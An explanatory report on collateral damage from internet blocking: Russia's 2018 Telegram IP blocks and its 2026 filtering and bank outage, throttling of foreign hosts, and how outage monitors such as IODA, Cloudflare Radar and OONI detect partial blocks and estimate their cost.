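Providers downloaded the blocklist from Roskomnadzor as a digitally signed file, which changed at least once an hour. The public could only look up one address or name at a time, but a public repository called Zapret had held leaked copies of the list since November 2012. Activists also ran a tracking site, usher2.club, and Juri's post refers readers to it for live totals. The figure of almost 16 million blocked IP addresses in *Russia's federal censor blocks millions of IP addresses in crackdown on Telegram*, a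 report by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, also came from a tracking site.

Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Control*, checked whether the leaks were genuine. They obtained five copies of the list that carried Roskomnadzor's digital signature and compared each with the Zapret copy from the same time. The number of entries in both, divided by the number in either, was above 0.99. That is strong evidence that the repository recorded real orders. (The paper dates the Telegram block to 2017, which is a slip.)

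Evdokimov co-authored that study, and his totals and the trackers' probably all come from the same leaked list. Their agreement therefore shows that he and the trackers added up the list in similar ways, but it doesn't independently confirm the totals.

Adding up the blocked addresses was slightly complicated because some subnets on the list lay inside others. Evdokimov gives three examples, in which the three larger subnets had 8.4 million addresses in total and the three inside them had 1.2 million. Adding the sizes of all six would count those 1.2 million twice, an error of about 6% of the peak total. Neither Evdokimov nor Juri explains whether the published totals remove such overlaps, but the error would be small compared with the uncertainty about what providers did next.

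### Listed addresses and blocked addresses

Russian law required providers to block what was on the list but did not specify how. In 2018 providers owned the filtering equipment, and Roskomnadzor checked their compliance with Revisor, a small monitoring device it placed in their networks. Some providers did their best to comply, according to Evdokimov. Others worked out what Revisor tested, or isolated it in a "sandbox", where it may not have had the same access as customers.

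Many providers carried out the blocking orders late or not at all. Evdokimov shows one delayed block in data from RIPE Atlas devices. Ermoshina and Musiani interviewed 23 technical experts, providers, journalists and activists, and found that small and medium providers did not always comply. They also say Telegram was never completely blocked and many people could use it without special tools. They could not interview the largest providers, so their evidence is weakest for the companies with the most customers.

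Providers also blocked addresses that were not on the list. The addresses listed for a banned site were often out of date, but Revisor looked up the site's current ones, so providers fed current DNS answers into their filters to avoid fines. Anyone who controlled a banned domain could then point it at somebody else's address and get that address blocked. Evdokimov also describes proxy servers that became unreachable through some providers before being added to the official list.

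Nobody published a provider-by-provider test of the subnets during the 2018 campaign. The nearest substitute is from a year later, when Ramesh and colleagues tested the list of April 24, 2019 from 14 home connections and 6 data centres in Russia. The home connections had far more blocking than the data centres. According to a machine-generated summary of the paper by Lantern, which builds tools to get around censorship, nine of the 14 home connections had more than 90% of 98,098 listed domains blocked, and the other five had at least 49% blocked.

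Those results cover domain names, which a provider can filter without blocking any IP addresses, so we can't use them to work out what share of the 19 million addresses a typical customer lost access to. They do show that the same blocklist could affect customers of different providers very differently.

Many addresses on the blocklist may have had no service running when they were tested in 2019. Before testing from Russia, Ramesh and colleagues tried to connect to each address from 13 places abroad. Of the 324,695 addresses listed individually, 37% answered, compared with 77% of those in the listed subnets. The test used only the port for unencrypted web traffic, so it would have missed a mail server or the server behind a phone app.

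### The services that failed

Evdokimov estimated that the blocks affected about 34,000 services with names ending in .ru, .рф or .su, the three Russian top-level domains. His notes do not record how he matched names to addresses or whether he checked that the sites worked. The estimate also leaves out every foreign service that Russians used, although Roskomnadzor was blocking foreign clouds.

Roskomnadzor said that no significant sites were affected. Evdokimov found addresses on the blocklist that belonged to VK, Russia's largest social network, and to the analytics and advertising services of Yandex, its largest search company. The regulator also denied blocking Google Play, Google Drive and google.ru. Google's name servers return different addresses to users in different networks, so Evdokimov queried them for the addresses each network would get and found dozens of Google's addresses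 on the blocklist. If Roskomnadzor had checked only the addresses returned to one network, it could have missed them.

The fullest record of what stopped working is Meduza's *The damage done*, which listed 24 kinds of disruption about two weeks into the campaign. Several spread from one service to others that depended on it, and a count of blocked domains would miss most of these effects. When Google's reCAPTCHA, which websites use to keep out automated visitors, stopped loading, the Russian Association of Motor Insurers sold about a quarter of its usual number of online policies on April 23. The video site Coub switched off its reCAPTCHA checks and reportedly got thousands of fake accounts. Dental scanners stopped working because they could not reach a server that checked their licences, and a car-sharing app worked but showed no maps.

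Meduza warned that it could not verify the causes. The problems had started after the crackdown, but some of the affected services may not have used blocked addresses. Roskomnadzor denied responsibility and complained of "unverified reports", but it opened a hotline for reporting sites blocked by accident.

The evidence varies a lot between entries. Govorit Moskva, a Moscow radio station, gave a fairly specific cause for its outage, saying that providers had blocked a subnet it used. The complaints about a dictionary site came only from users, and its owner had reported no outage. The online checkouts of O'Key, a supermarket chain, failed for about half of April 17. The company blamed its data provider, Beeline, while a local news site suggested a link to the Telegram blocks. Both explanations could be right if Beeline was carrying out the blocking order.

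Meduza's list is good evidence of the kinds of service that can fail when a government blocks cloud subnets. It can't be used to estimate how many services failed, because people are more likely to report a failure they can blame on the censor, and nobody had a list of the services that kept working.

### The estimate that 97% was collateral

The estimate mentioned earlier, that 97% of the internet resources blocked in Russia were collateral, dates from June 2017, before the Telegram campaign. It became more widely known through the *Third Party Intervention Submission* (2017), which the European Information Society Institute (EISi) sent to the European Court of Human Rights. The case concerned a site that shared an address with a banned one. According to Cloudflare, the court ruled in 2020 that blocking such sites arbitrarily interfered with their owners' rights.

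EISi took its numbers from the website of Roskomsvoboda, a Russian project that campaigns for freedom of information online. It does not define a "resource" or explain how Roskomsvoboda identified the collateral ones. Roskomsvoboda most likely looked up which other names share each listed address. If so, the 97% was calculated from the blocklist, on the assumption that every provider blocked by address.

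Many providers did not have to block by IP address. EISi's own submission cites a Roskomnadzor statement that 50–55% of providers had to because they lacked equipment to inspect traffic. Cloudflare's summary that Russia blocked exclusively by IP address is therefore too strong. But the share of providers doesn't show how many customers were affected. Rostelecom, with 38% of the broadband market, had said in 2013 that it could not use more precise methods, so address blocking may well have affected most people.

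The count probably includes dead and parked sites too. In the Italian study of Piracy Shield, 73% of the affected names did not answer a web request. If that were also true of Roskomsvoboda's 6,335,850 collateral resources, and all 186,779 targets were live, then:

- Working collateral resources = 6,335,850 × 0.27 ≈ 1.71 million
- Collateral share = 1.71 / (1.71 + 0.19) ≈ 90%
- Collateral resources per target ≈ 9, down from 34

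The conclusion that Russia's blocking was indiscriminate survives this correction easily. The size of the damage falls by almost three quarters.

The 97% figure also doesn't apply to the Telegram campaign. Telegram's own addresses made up about 0.04% of those listed at the peak. Counted by address, more than 99.9% of the blocking would be collateral, even if Telegram was also using several thousand cloud addresses. The two percentages measure different things, and many of the listed addresses may have had no site behind them.

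### Telegram becomes unreachable in 2026

Roskomnadzor now depends less on providers' cooperation because it has installed its own filtering equipment, known by the Russian initials TSPU, inside their networks and controls it directly. Outsiders cannot see the equipment's rules, so researchers have had to go back to inferring them from failed connections.

The new system was much more effective against Telegram. In 2018, the service had stayed easy to reach even with 19 million addresses on the list. *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, reports that only 5% of attempts to reach Telegram without a virtual private network (VPN) succeeded in the first ten days of April 2026. Roskomnadzor had been tightening restrictions since August 2025.

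Many people bypassed the block. OSW estimates that at least 40% of Russians use a VPN. Pro-government channels on Telegram lost about 40% of their views in late March, while opposition channels, whose readers were more likely to have a VPN, lost 17%.

The filters now also look for VPN traffic itself, which causes overblocking that no list of addresses would show. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's VPN crackdown disrupts banks, marketplaces and government services* (2026) quotes Lolita Piven, a specialist at IT-Balance, as saying that the equipment sometimes restricts ordinary traffic because it behaves like the traffic the equipment is meant to stop. In April, a test of the filters at a main network hub in Novosibirsk slowed nearly all traffic, but a fibre-optic cable also broke, so it is unclear how much of the disruption the test caused.

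In mid-April, on the government's instructions, more than 20 large Russian platforms, including Sberbank, Yandex and the state services portal Gosuslugi, began turning away users who had a VPN switched on. After that, someone who couldn't open a banking app might have been blocked by a faulty filter or deliberately refused by the bank. In a survey by Russia's main business lobby, 85% of companies called the effects of internet restrictions critical or significant, but that figure combines all of these causes.

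### The bank outage of April 3

The most serious incident blamed on the 2026 filters is still unexplained. On the morning of Friday, April 3, customers of Sberbank, VTB, T-Bank and other large banks could not pay by card, transfer money, withdraw cash or open their banking apps. The Record's *Major outage hits Russian banking apps, metro payments across regions* reports that turnstiles in the Moscow metro also stopped taking cards, and staff let passengers through free to prevent crowding.

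*Mass Outage Hits Sberbank and Other Major Russian Lenders* (The Moscow Times, 2026) puts the start at around 10 a.m. and Sberbank's recovery at noon. Most of the evidence for the outage's size comes from complaints to tracking sites. *Major outage cripples Russian banking apps and metro payments nationwide* (Paganini, 2026) cites more than 3,300 complaints about Sberbank in one hour. The banks have tens of millions of customers between them, so that count helps time the outage but can't show how many people it affected.

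One explanation is that the filters failed under load. www1.ru (2026) summarises a since-deleted Forbes Russia report in which two sources from the cybersecurity and telecoms industries said the TSPU equipment could not cope with all its accumulated rules. One stressed that this was an assumption based on indirect evidence, without data from inside the network. Bloomberg's *Russia's VPN Crackdown Caused Bank Outage, Telegram Founder Says* (2026) reports that Pavel Durov also blamed the VPN crackdown, but he has an obvious interest in the matter. Bloomberg drew partly on another outlet, The Bell, so these reports may not be independent.

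The timing of the outage is consistent with an overloaded filter, but it is weak evidence for one. NV's *Payments fail, cash dries up as outage cripples Russia's biggest banks* reports that restrictions on Telegram rose from 70% to 80% in the three days before the outage. But Roskomnadzor spent weeks tightening its filters, so an outage on almost any day that spring would have come soon after some new restriction. An overloaded filter should also have disrupted other services on the same networks, but most reports from that morning concern banks and payments.

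Roskomnadzor may instead have blocked addresses that the banks themselves used, which would better explain why banks suffered most. The Telegram news channel Mash reported this, citing its own unnamed sources. The Record attributes much the same explanation to Forbes Russia, while www1.ru attributes only the overload theory to Forbes. The Forbes original has been deleted, so it is hard to tell which summary is right. Nobody has published a bank address that was blocked or a test showing that connections to one failed.

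The VPN filters may also have blocked the banks' own traffic. Fyodor Muzalevsky of the security firm RTM Group thought it "highly probable" that VPN blocking had contributed. Companies use VPNs to run equipment remotely, and in 2018 a St Petersburg bicycle-rental firm lost contact with its stations when Roskomnadzor blocked the VPN services it relied on. Cash machines could lose contact in the same way, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

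Russia's National Payment Card System, which belongs to the central bank, blamed the outage on a "technical failure at one of the banks" and said its own systems were working normally. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's banks face major service outages amid internet crackdown* cites the newspaper Kommersant, which traced the problem to Sberbank's payment services, perhaps complicated by customers' use of VPNs. Sberbank processes card payments for more shops than any other bank, so its failure would also stop customers of other banks from paying. VTB, Alfa-Bank and T-Bank all said their own systems were working and the trouble was with other banks' cards.

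This explanation accounts well for the failed card payments, but less well for the reports that VTB's and T-Bank's apps also failed. It is the only explanation that an institution with access to the systems has given on the record. Sberbank never gave a cause, and none of the institutions published technical details. They also cannot freely accuse Roskomnadzor. T-Bank blamed "external factors", which could mean Sberbank or the filters.

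The two kinds of explanation could both be true. If a filter had cut off part of Sberbank's systems, the payment operator would have seen a technical failure at one bank.

Roskomnadzor made it harder to establish whether its blocking had caused the bank disruptions. Meduza's *Russia's internet regulator orders outlets to delete reports linking bank disruptions* (2026) says the agency ordered news outlets to remove stories that blamed its blocking, and that Forbes and Mash complied. Natalia Kasperskaya, a co-founder of the security company Kaspersky Lab, had publicly blamed Roskomnadzor. Officials reportedly told her that the cause was inside Sberbank, and Meduza's *Russia's internet regulator blames Rostelecom network fault for widespread outages* (2026) says she had to apologise. The deletions and the apology are evidence of pressure, but they don't show whether the original claim was true.

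Bank apps also fail for reasons other than censorship. On April 6, another outage hit Alfa-Bank, Gosuslugi, several telecoms companies and Rostelecom's home internet service, and Roskomnadzor blamed a fault in Rostelecom's network. *Рунет пережил тотальный сбой. Причиной были неполадки в «Ростелекоме»* (CNews, 2026) also attributes a short August outage of large sites and bank apps to Rostelecom's network. If both attributions are correct, ordinary faults at one provider can produce much the same symptoms as those of April 3.

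### Foreign hosting in the autumn of 2026

Better measurements exist for a less visible restriction affecting foreign hosting companies, in which a site begins to load in Russia and then freezes after the first few kilobytes. *Первые 16 КБ ваши. Дальше российский интернет перестаёт отвечать за зарубежные серверы* (Antipov, 2026) reports tests that a software developer ran on November 5 and 6. The developer collected 435 test files at 154 hosting companies, confirmed that they all loaded in Europe, and then tried to download them over a home connection in Russia. About 87% loaded, and most of the others froze at around 16 kilobytes.

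The failures were concentrated in particular networks. In 14 of them every file froze, including 12 out of 12 at OVH and 11 out of 11 at GTHost. The network mattered more than the hosting company. Seven servers of the hosting company BlueVPS worked in its own network, while its servers on addresses belonging to OVH and two other networks froze. A small business could therefore be cut off because its hosting company rents addresses from an affected network, and switching to another company on the same network would not help.

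A second group, Red Atlas, ran tests on November 29 and 30. Antipov (2026), in *Под подозрением теперь адрес VPN-сервера. Red Atlas проверил версию о списке сетей*, gives the results:

| Network | Addresses showing the freeze |
|---|---|
| One MTS network, November 29 | 16 of 131 |
| The same MTS network, November 30 | 18 of 144 |
| Another MTS network | None |
| MegaFon | None of 114 |

MTS and MegaFon are both large mobile providers, and a customer's experience depended on the provider and even on which part of its network carried the connection. The affected addresses included Akamai CDN servers that delivered content for Apple and Microsoft. Red Atlas tested only one address for each domain, so its results don't show that either company's services were entirely unavailable.

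Such a selective pattern fits a list of restricted networks better than it fits congestion. The two investigations reached different conclusions about what triggers the freeze. The developer varied the packet size and found that home connections stopped after about 25 packets, however much data they carried. Red Atlas made its requests larger and found that the total amount of data mattered, though it tested this on only one address. They tested different networks, which may follow different rules. Both think a list of networks is possible, but no outsider has seen one or established which equipment is responsible.

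Each project has limits. The developer tested from a single city over two days, and a hosting company's test files may be in a different subnet from its customers' servers. By December 1 Red Atlas had confirmed the freeze at 12 of the 148 hosting companies in its catalogue. The restrictions also change. In June 2025 Cloudflare reported that Russian users received only the first 16 kilobytes of its customers' sites, but in the November test all 36 attempts to load sites behind Cloudflare succeeded.

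The rule OONI used in Spain counts failed TCP connections, so it would miss this restriction, which lets a connection open normally and freezes it later. A very short page may load completely while an online shop on the same server never finishes loading. To detect this, the developer's tool downloads 256 kilobytes over one connection and distinguishes a freeze from a slow transfer.

### What an address count is worth

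The 2018 total of blocked addresses is a reasonable measure of how far Roskomnadzor was willing to go, but a poor measure of damage, even for comparing one campaign with another. At its peak, the Russian list had about 550 addresses for every Russian service that Evdokimov counted as affected. In Spain, more than 400,000 domains were behind the 4 to 20 blocked addresses that OONI typically observed in the worst hours. The two studies used different lists of names, and Evdokimov's included only names with Russian endings, but these differences could hardly reverse a contrast this large.

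Between April and June 2018 the list shrank by about 80%, but the damage may not have fallen as much, because it depended on what the blocked addresses were used for. Unblocking a million unused cloud addresses would have restored nothing, while thousands of online forms might have worked again after the removal of one address that served reCAPTCHA.

In 2026, counting unreachable addresses no longer works as a measure of disruption, because a filter that acts on the behaviour of traffic, or cuts a connection after 16 kilobytes, can disrupt a service without making any address unreachable. The leaked list from 2018 is still valuable because a researcher can look up which services were using the addresses it names and ask their operators what failed, which nobody finished doing at the time.

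## Detecting collateral outages while they happen

In June 2026, 16 months after Spain's football blocks began, OONI published its count of the domains they affected. A regulator or provider that wants to lift a harmful block quickly needs to learn of the damage within minutes or hours. Several systems monitor the internet for outages in near real time, but most look for whole countries or networks going offline. They are much worse at detecting the loss of thousands of small websites in a country whose internet otherwise works.

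### The available signals

One way to detect an outage is to send short test messages, or pings, to machines in a country and see whether they reply. Internet Outage Detection and Analysis (IODA), a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, pings about 4.2 million subnets of 256 addresses at least once every ten minutes, according to *Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023). A similar system at ISI, a research institute at the University of Southern California, sends up to 15 pings to a subnet in each round and stops at the first reply. It records an outage only after a vote among probing machines at six locations, so a fault near one of them isn't mistaken for an outage.

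Probing of this kind misses outages shorter than about ten minutes in a single subnet, which *Durbin* (2024) tries to detect by watching each subnet's ordinary traffic instead. A more basic limitation is that pings from abroad can't show whether people in the country can open a particular foreign website. They only test whether machines there can answer, so a Spanish block on a Cloudflare address has no effect on the results.

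Routing data can reveal a shutdown even sooner. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can deliver traffic to, and IODA counts the visible subnets in each country every five minutes. Cloudflare reports that in January 2026, nearly all of Iran's IPv6 routes disappeared several hours before its traffic fell to almost nothing. But a government can leave the routes in place and filter the traffic. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) tested every announced Iranian address range from outside and found that stable routes could hide such filtering.

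A large CDN can instead look for a fall in visits. Cloudflare's public dashboard, Radar, compares traffic from each country and many large networks with a forecast based on the previous four weeks. Cloudflare gives example thresholds of 40% below the forecast for a full hour, or 60% below it in the latest 15 minutes. It chose a cautious rule to limit false alarms, and accepts that the system misses shallower drops.

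Cloudflare also publishes near-real-time figures on connections that end in a reset or timeout within their first ten packets. A rise can indicate filtering, but about 20% of new connections to Cloudflare end this way, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils new dashboard for tracking TCP connection anomalies*. Cloudflare lists scanning, attacks and ordinary connection problems among the causes. The figures also omit connections where a provider discards the visitor's first packet, because Cloudflare never receives it.

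Browser error reports can fill that gap because they come from the visitor's side. With Network Error Logging, a website sends browsers instructions for reporting failed connections. The instructions arrive with the site's content, so a browser that has never loaded the site can't send a report. The browser also needs a working route to the server that collects the reports.

Volunteer tests are more specific, since OONI publishes results for individual addresses and providers as they arrive. But they can detect an outage only if someone tests an affected address during the outage.

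User complaints can arrive within minutes and cover sites that nobody monitors, but they seldom identify the cause. In Spain, customers of Movistar and Digi complained that some sites had stopped working, and the providers at first gave no explanation. TechNadu's *Spain Faces Internet Chaos Amid Cloudflare, ISP, and LaLiga Blocking Controversy* reports that a system administrator shared route traces from 200 points around the country, which linked the failures to particular Cloudflare addresses. APNIC's *IODA* (2024) points out that people who are offline often can't tell anyone. That matters less in a partial block, which may leave social media working, but visitors to a small site may assume the site itself has failed.

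| Signal | Typical delay | Smallest event it can flag | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active probing | 10–11 minutes | One subnet, or a 20% drop in a country for an IODA alert | Blocks on foreign sites |
| Withdrawn routes | 5 minutes | A drop of just over 1% in a country's visible subnets | Filtering that leaves routes in place |
| CDN traffic volume | 15 minutes to an hour | A 40–60% drop in a country or large network | Losses at small sites |
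| Volunteer tests | Up to an hour under OONI's Spanish rule | One address on one provider | Addresses that nobody tests |
| Browser error reports | Soon after a failed visit | One failed visit | Sites without the feature and first-time visitors |
| User complaints | Minutes | One user's problem | The cause, and users who are fully offline |

### How IODA decides that something is wrong

IODA compares the latest counts with a recent baseline. Besides routes and pings, it uses a "telescope", a large range of unused addresses that receives stray traffic from misconfigured and infected machines. If a country goes offline, its share of that traffic disappears. Bischof and colleagues describe the procedure:

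1. Divide time into intervals of five minutes for routes and telescope traffic, and ten minutes for pings.
2. In each interval, count a country's subnets with a visible route, its subnets that answer pings, and its addresses that send traffic to the telescope. A route counts as visible if at least half of the networks that supply full routing data have it.
3. Find the median count over the previous 24 hours for routes, or the previous seven days for the other two signals.
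4. Issue an alert if the current count is below 99% of the median for routes, 80% for pings or 25% for the telescope.

The thresholds differ because telescope traffic varies far more than routes do. Suppose 1,000 subnets in a country normally have visible routes and 900 of them answer pings. A provider with 150 of the answering subnets goes offline but keeps its routes. The other 750 still answer, which is 83% of the median, so IODA issues no alert. If the provider also withdraws its routes, the route count falls to 850 and triggers an alert within minutes.

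IODA's staff then check the alert by hand. They record an outage if a clear, lasting drop appears in two signals at once, or in one signal and an independent outside source. They also check whether the same drop appears in unrelated parts of the world, which would suggest a fault in IODA's equipment.

This process misses many events. *Gaps in the Record* (Cheek, Bischof and colleagues, 2026) examined 73 national shutdowns between 2022 and 2024 that the digital rights group Access Now recorded but IODA's list omitted. In Ukraine in November 2024, the ping signal stayed at about 90% of normal for days and never crossed the 80% threshold. In Sudan it fell from 90% to 40% over six days. If that fall was steady and followed a stable week, the rule would have taken about two days to issue an alert. In a few other cases, including one in Iran, the alerts worked but nobody added the event to the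 list.

Different monitoring systems also disagree about individual events. In *Stitching the Internet's Blind Spots*, Künzig, Vollhardt and colleagues (2026) compared 2024 data from IODA, ISI and Cloudflare, and found that 81% of IODA's events and 90% of ISI's matched nothing in the other two datasets. Many of these may be real but small outages, since the datasets define an outage differently. About half of the events on Cloudflare's hand-checked list overlapped with one in ISI's data. Some of those matches are probably coincidences, because ISI's system recorded 8.3 million events that year and Cloudflare's events typically lasted 14 hours.

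### Why a partial block barely shows

A national shutdown is easy to see. When Tanzania cut off the internet during its election on October 29, 2025, traffic fell by more than 90%, and the disruption lasted about 26 hours, according to Cloudflare.

A shutdown of only some providers is much harder to notice. In Senegal in the summer of 2023, traffic from two providers fell almost to zero during each outage, but Cloudflare's national total hardly changed. Cheek and colleagues found no visible change in IODA's route or ping signals either. IODA had only 10 or 11 responding subnets to observe at one of the two providers, compared with about 540 at the country's largest. Yet Google searches from Senegal peaked 30–40% lower than on the days before, which suggests that many people were affected.

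Blocking a few addresses is even harder to detect, because every provider stays online. Suppose a CDN expects a million requests a minute from a country and receives 980,000, a drop of 2%. Cloudflare's example threshold for a sustained drop is 40%, 20 times as large. Its system also filters out any shortfall smaller than 10% of the normal range of traffic. If the country's traffic usually runs from 400,000 requests a minute at night to 1.2 million in the evening, a shortfall would have to reach at least 80,000 before it could count, four times the actual loss.

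A 2% threshold would produce constant false alarms, especially during football matches. Cloudflare's *How the UEFA Euro 2024 football games are impacting local Internet traffic* (2024) found that traffic fell by an average of 6% in European countries while their national teams played. Cloudflare reports that traffic in Spain fell 7% during the first half of the country's match against Croatia and 9% during the second. Spanish providers did not begin blocking addresses during matches until eight months later. Matches can also raise traffic. *How the 2026 World Cup affected Internet traffic*, by Zejnilovic, Contente and Ohlsen, found that traffic in Bosnia and Herzegovina fell to about 70% of normal during an evening match but at times more than doubled during one at 2 a.m. League matches probably affect traffic less than these tournament matches, but they could still hide a 2% change.

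The missing 20,000 requests are obvious once the CDN separates its traffic by provider and destination address. Suppose provider A has blocked one address that serves 5,000 small sites, each of which normally gets four requests a minute from A's customers:

| Traffic | Expected requests per minute | Received | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 1,000,000 | 980,000 | −2% |
| Provider A, all addresses | 200,000 | 180,000 | −10% |
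| Provider A, blocked address | 20,000 | 0 | −100% |
| Provider A, all other addresses | 180,000 | 180,000 | 0% |
| Provider B, same blocked address | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0% |

The CDN could notice the missing traffic at that address within a minute. The owner of a small site has much less traffic to judge from. If a site averages one request an hour from A's customers and visits are independent, three hours without a request will happen by chance about 5% of the time.

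The 2% figure also doesn't measure how many sites are down, since a single busy site could account for the same loss. Only the CDN can look up how many sites use the silent address. Radar publishes traffic anomalies for countries and networks, so outsiders can see at most the first two rows of the table.

### Telling a block from an ordinary fault

Even if an address stops responding completely, that doesn't prove someone blocked it. Cloudflare warns that its data on resets and timeouts can't show who or what caused them. National traffic data is ambiguous too. TechRadar's *Bad updates, broken cables and blackouts* reports that an accidental power blackout in Tanzania looked almost identical in Cloudflare's data to the deliberate election shutdown. Investigators can rule out many innocent explanations by comparing the failure with the blocking order, other providers, an unaffected control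 and what happens afterwards.

If an order takes effect at 9 p.m., connections should start to fail at about that time. Bischof notes in *First Interdisciplinary, Longitudinal Study of Internet Shutdowns and Outages* that ordered national shutdowns are much more likely than other outages to start on the hour. According to Lantern's machine-generated summary of the research, 67.7% of these shutdowns came exactly one, two, three or four days after the previous one, compared with 0.17% of other outages. But planned maintenance can also start on the hour, and outsiders often can't see the order. The Spanish court ruling lists 123 addresses but lets the rights holders add "successor" addresses, according to Coinerella. The public can therefore check failures against the match schedule, but not against a full list of blocked addresses.

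Comparing access across providers helps to exclude a fault at the website. A server crash cuts off everyone, so if only some providers' customers lose access, the cause is probably in those providers' networks or on their routes to the site. It could still be a damaged cable rather than blocking.

Tests should include a control on the same provider as well as one outside the country. If the provider's customers can reach a neighbouring address at the same CDN but not the suspect one, a general fault between the provider and the CDN is unlikely.

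Finally, access should return when the provider lifts the block, without any change by the site's operator. Recovery alone is weak evidence, because most faults also end. The evidence is much stronger if access returns at the announced time, or if the address fails and recovers on the same schedule several times.

The cause of Russia's bank outage on April 3, 2026, remains disputed partly because outsiders could check little except its timing.

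### One address through the Spanish football season

Spain's football blocks are close to an ideal case for these comparisons. The match schedule is public, the blocks recur almost every week, and several providers apply them. To follow the timing at 188.114.97.5, the Cloudflare address mentioned earlier, OONI gave each period a score based on the number of failed connections, *F*, and successful ones, *S*:

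Score = log((*F* + 0.5) / (*S* + 0.5))

A positive score means that most connections failed, and a negative one that most succeeded. Adding 0.5 to each count avoids dividing by zero and keeps the score closer to zero when there are few tests. With natural logarithms, some possible results are:

| Failed | Successful | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0 | 3.7 |
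| 0 | 20 | −3.7 |

OONI's hourly blocking rule gives the same result for two failures out of two tests as for 20 out of 20, but the two cases get different scores. A score of zero can mean either conflicting results or no tests. The formula also counts every test as separate evidence, even when all the tests come from one device.

The score rose and fell with the matches on the seven networks mentioned earlier, and the pattern on Telefónica's network was among the most consistent. OONI found little sign of blocking outside match times on most providers. The Frankfurt control helped rule out faults at the address.

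Such a pattern is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If matches took up 10% of the week, the chance of five independent faults all beginning during matches would be 1 in 100,000. Congestion is a more plausible explanation, because millions of people stream video during a match, but it should slow many addresses at once. It would not normally stop nearly all connections to one address before kick-off and then clear soon after the final whistle.

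OONI chose this address because volunteers had tested it during every match window and it had shown signs of blocking in at least one. That makes it useful for studying timing, but not for estimating how often providers blocked other addresses. OONI did this analysis afterwards, but it publishes test results as they arrive, so anyone could have calculated the score during a match. A single, unannounced block on an address that volunteers rarely test would have no schedule to compare with and perhaps no score other than zero.

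### China's 74-minute block on port 443

A short, unexpected event is much harder to study. At about 00:34 Beijing time on August 20, 2025, China's national filter began breaking all connections on port 443, which encrypted websites normally use. The disruption ended by 01:48. Wu (2025) reconstructed the event in *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025*, written for GFW Report, a site that monitors Chinese censorship. Wu credits users' prompt reports with making any measurements possible.

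Wu tested connections from a rented machine in Beijing to a server abroad, and also sent traffic into China from several places outside. A packet capture from 01:31, almost an hour after the block began, shows that when the Beijing machine tried to open a connection, the filter sent it three forged packets to end the attempt. The filter sent three more when the foreign server replied.

Connections from abroad also failed, but for these the filter reacted only to the Chinese server's reply, not to the visitor's opening packet. Wu confirmed this by sending packets to a nearby Chinese address with no open port. That address never replied, and no forged packets came back.

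The filter did not affect other common ports, including port 80 for unencrypted websites and port 22 for remote logins. Wu also started a scan of all 65,535 ports at 01:48, but the forged packets had stopped by then. The scan got no usable reply from any port, so it is better evidence that the forged packets had stopped than that normal connections had resumed.

After the event, Wu triggered China's known filters over the same route and compared their forged packets with the ones from that night. None matched exactly. The known equipment sends three identical packets, but the packets from that night had values that rose by one each time. Wu concluded that the cause was either a new device or a known one in an unfamiliar or misconfigured state. The packets can't show whether anyone intended the block.

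The disruption affected a huge number of connections between China and the rest of the world, but it should have had little effect on IODA's route and ping signals, because forged packets on one port don't withdraw routes or stop machines from answering pings. Cheek and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Sudan in June 2022, when web traffic collapsed for about two hours a day while routes and pings hardly changed.

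### What observers can learn in minutes, hours and days

Within minutes, public monitors can detect a national shutdown, and a CDN can notice that one of its busy addresses has stopped receiving traffic from a particular provider. Users may already be complaining. Someone with a test machine in the right network can confirm that connections to a specific address are failing and record how they fail. At this stage, nobody outside the CDN is likely to know how many sites are affected.

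Over the next few hours, volunteer tests may show which providers are involved and whether neighbouring addresses still work. Researchers who already have a recent map from addresses to domains can make a first estimate of how many domains are affected. OONI's map of Spain was never more than about six hours old once its regular scans began. A first estimate would still include dead sites and the block's intended targets, which take longer to remove.

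The cause becomes much clearer after days of data, especially if the block recurs. Partial restrictions can take even longer to explain. Russia's 16-kilobyte limit on sites behind Cloudflare began on June 9, 2025. Mediazona reported it ten days later in *The 16‑kilobyte curtain. How Russia's new data‑capping censorship is throttling Cloudflare* (2025), before Cloudflare had answered the outlet's questions. Mediazona covered Cloudflare's own account on June 27 in *The 16‑kilobyte curtain, confirmed. Cloudflare accuses Russia of throttling its traffic* (2025).

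Cloudflare had relevant data from the start, but no single measurement was enough to explain the failures. Tremante and Starzak, in *Russian Internet users are unable to access the open Internet*, combined a fall in Russian traffic with browser error reports, lost packets and a rise in connections that broke soon after data began to flow. Packet loss alone could have had another cause. Reports from outside the company supplied the 16-kilobyte limit that explained the other measurements. Sending 16 kilobytes takes 10 to 14 packets, and Cloudflare's data on broken connections covered only the first ten, so it captured only some of the failures.

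Establishing when an outage ended can take just as long. The Internet Society's tracker recorded Bangladesh's July 2024 shutdown as ending on July 23, but when Künzig and colleagues combined the three outage datasets, they found that disruption continued until some time between July 28 and 31.

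## Turning lost access into a cost

LALIGA says illegal broadcasts cost Spanish football clubs €600–700 million a year. OONI quotes that figure but measured the damage from the league's blocks in domains, and a count of 554,507 domains can't be compared directly with a sum in euros. A Spanish court has upheld the blocking order. TorrentFreak's *Judge Confirms LaLiga's Right to Block Cloudflare in Pursuit of IPTV Pirates* quotes Cloudflare's complaint that the ruling did not address the harm to innocent consumers, websites and businesses. A judge who wants to weigh that harm against the benefit of blocking needs both in comparable terms, and multiplying the number of domains by an average price would not make them comparable.

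### What a domain count leaves out

A domain count gives every site the same weight, even if nobody in the country wanted to use it. OONI's Spanish list includes the websites of the Australian Senate, the Hopi tribal government in Arizona and the council of Bassetlaw, an English district. These sites probably have few visitors in Spain. Vercel, a hosting company whose addresses Spanish providers blocked, lists Tinybird, a Spanish startup, among the affected customers. Tinybird probably has many more visitors in Spain than those sites do.

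The count also doesn't include how long each site was blocked. The match schedule isn't a reliable substitute for measuring those hours, because Del Valle (2026) reported in *Movistar’s anti-piracy measures blocking legit streams* that Movistar customers had trouble even when no LALIGA match was on.

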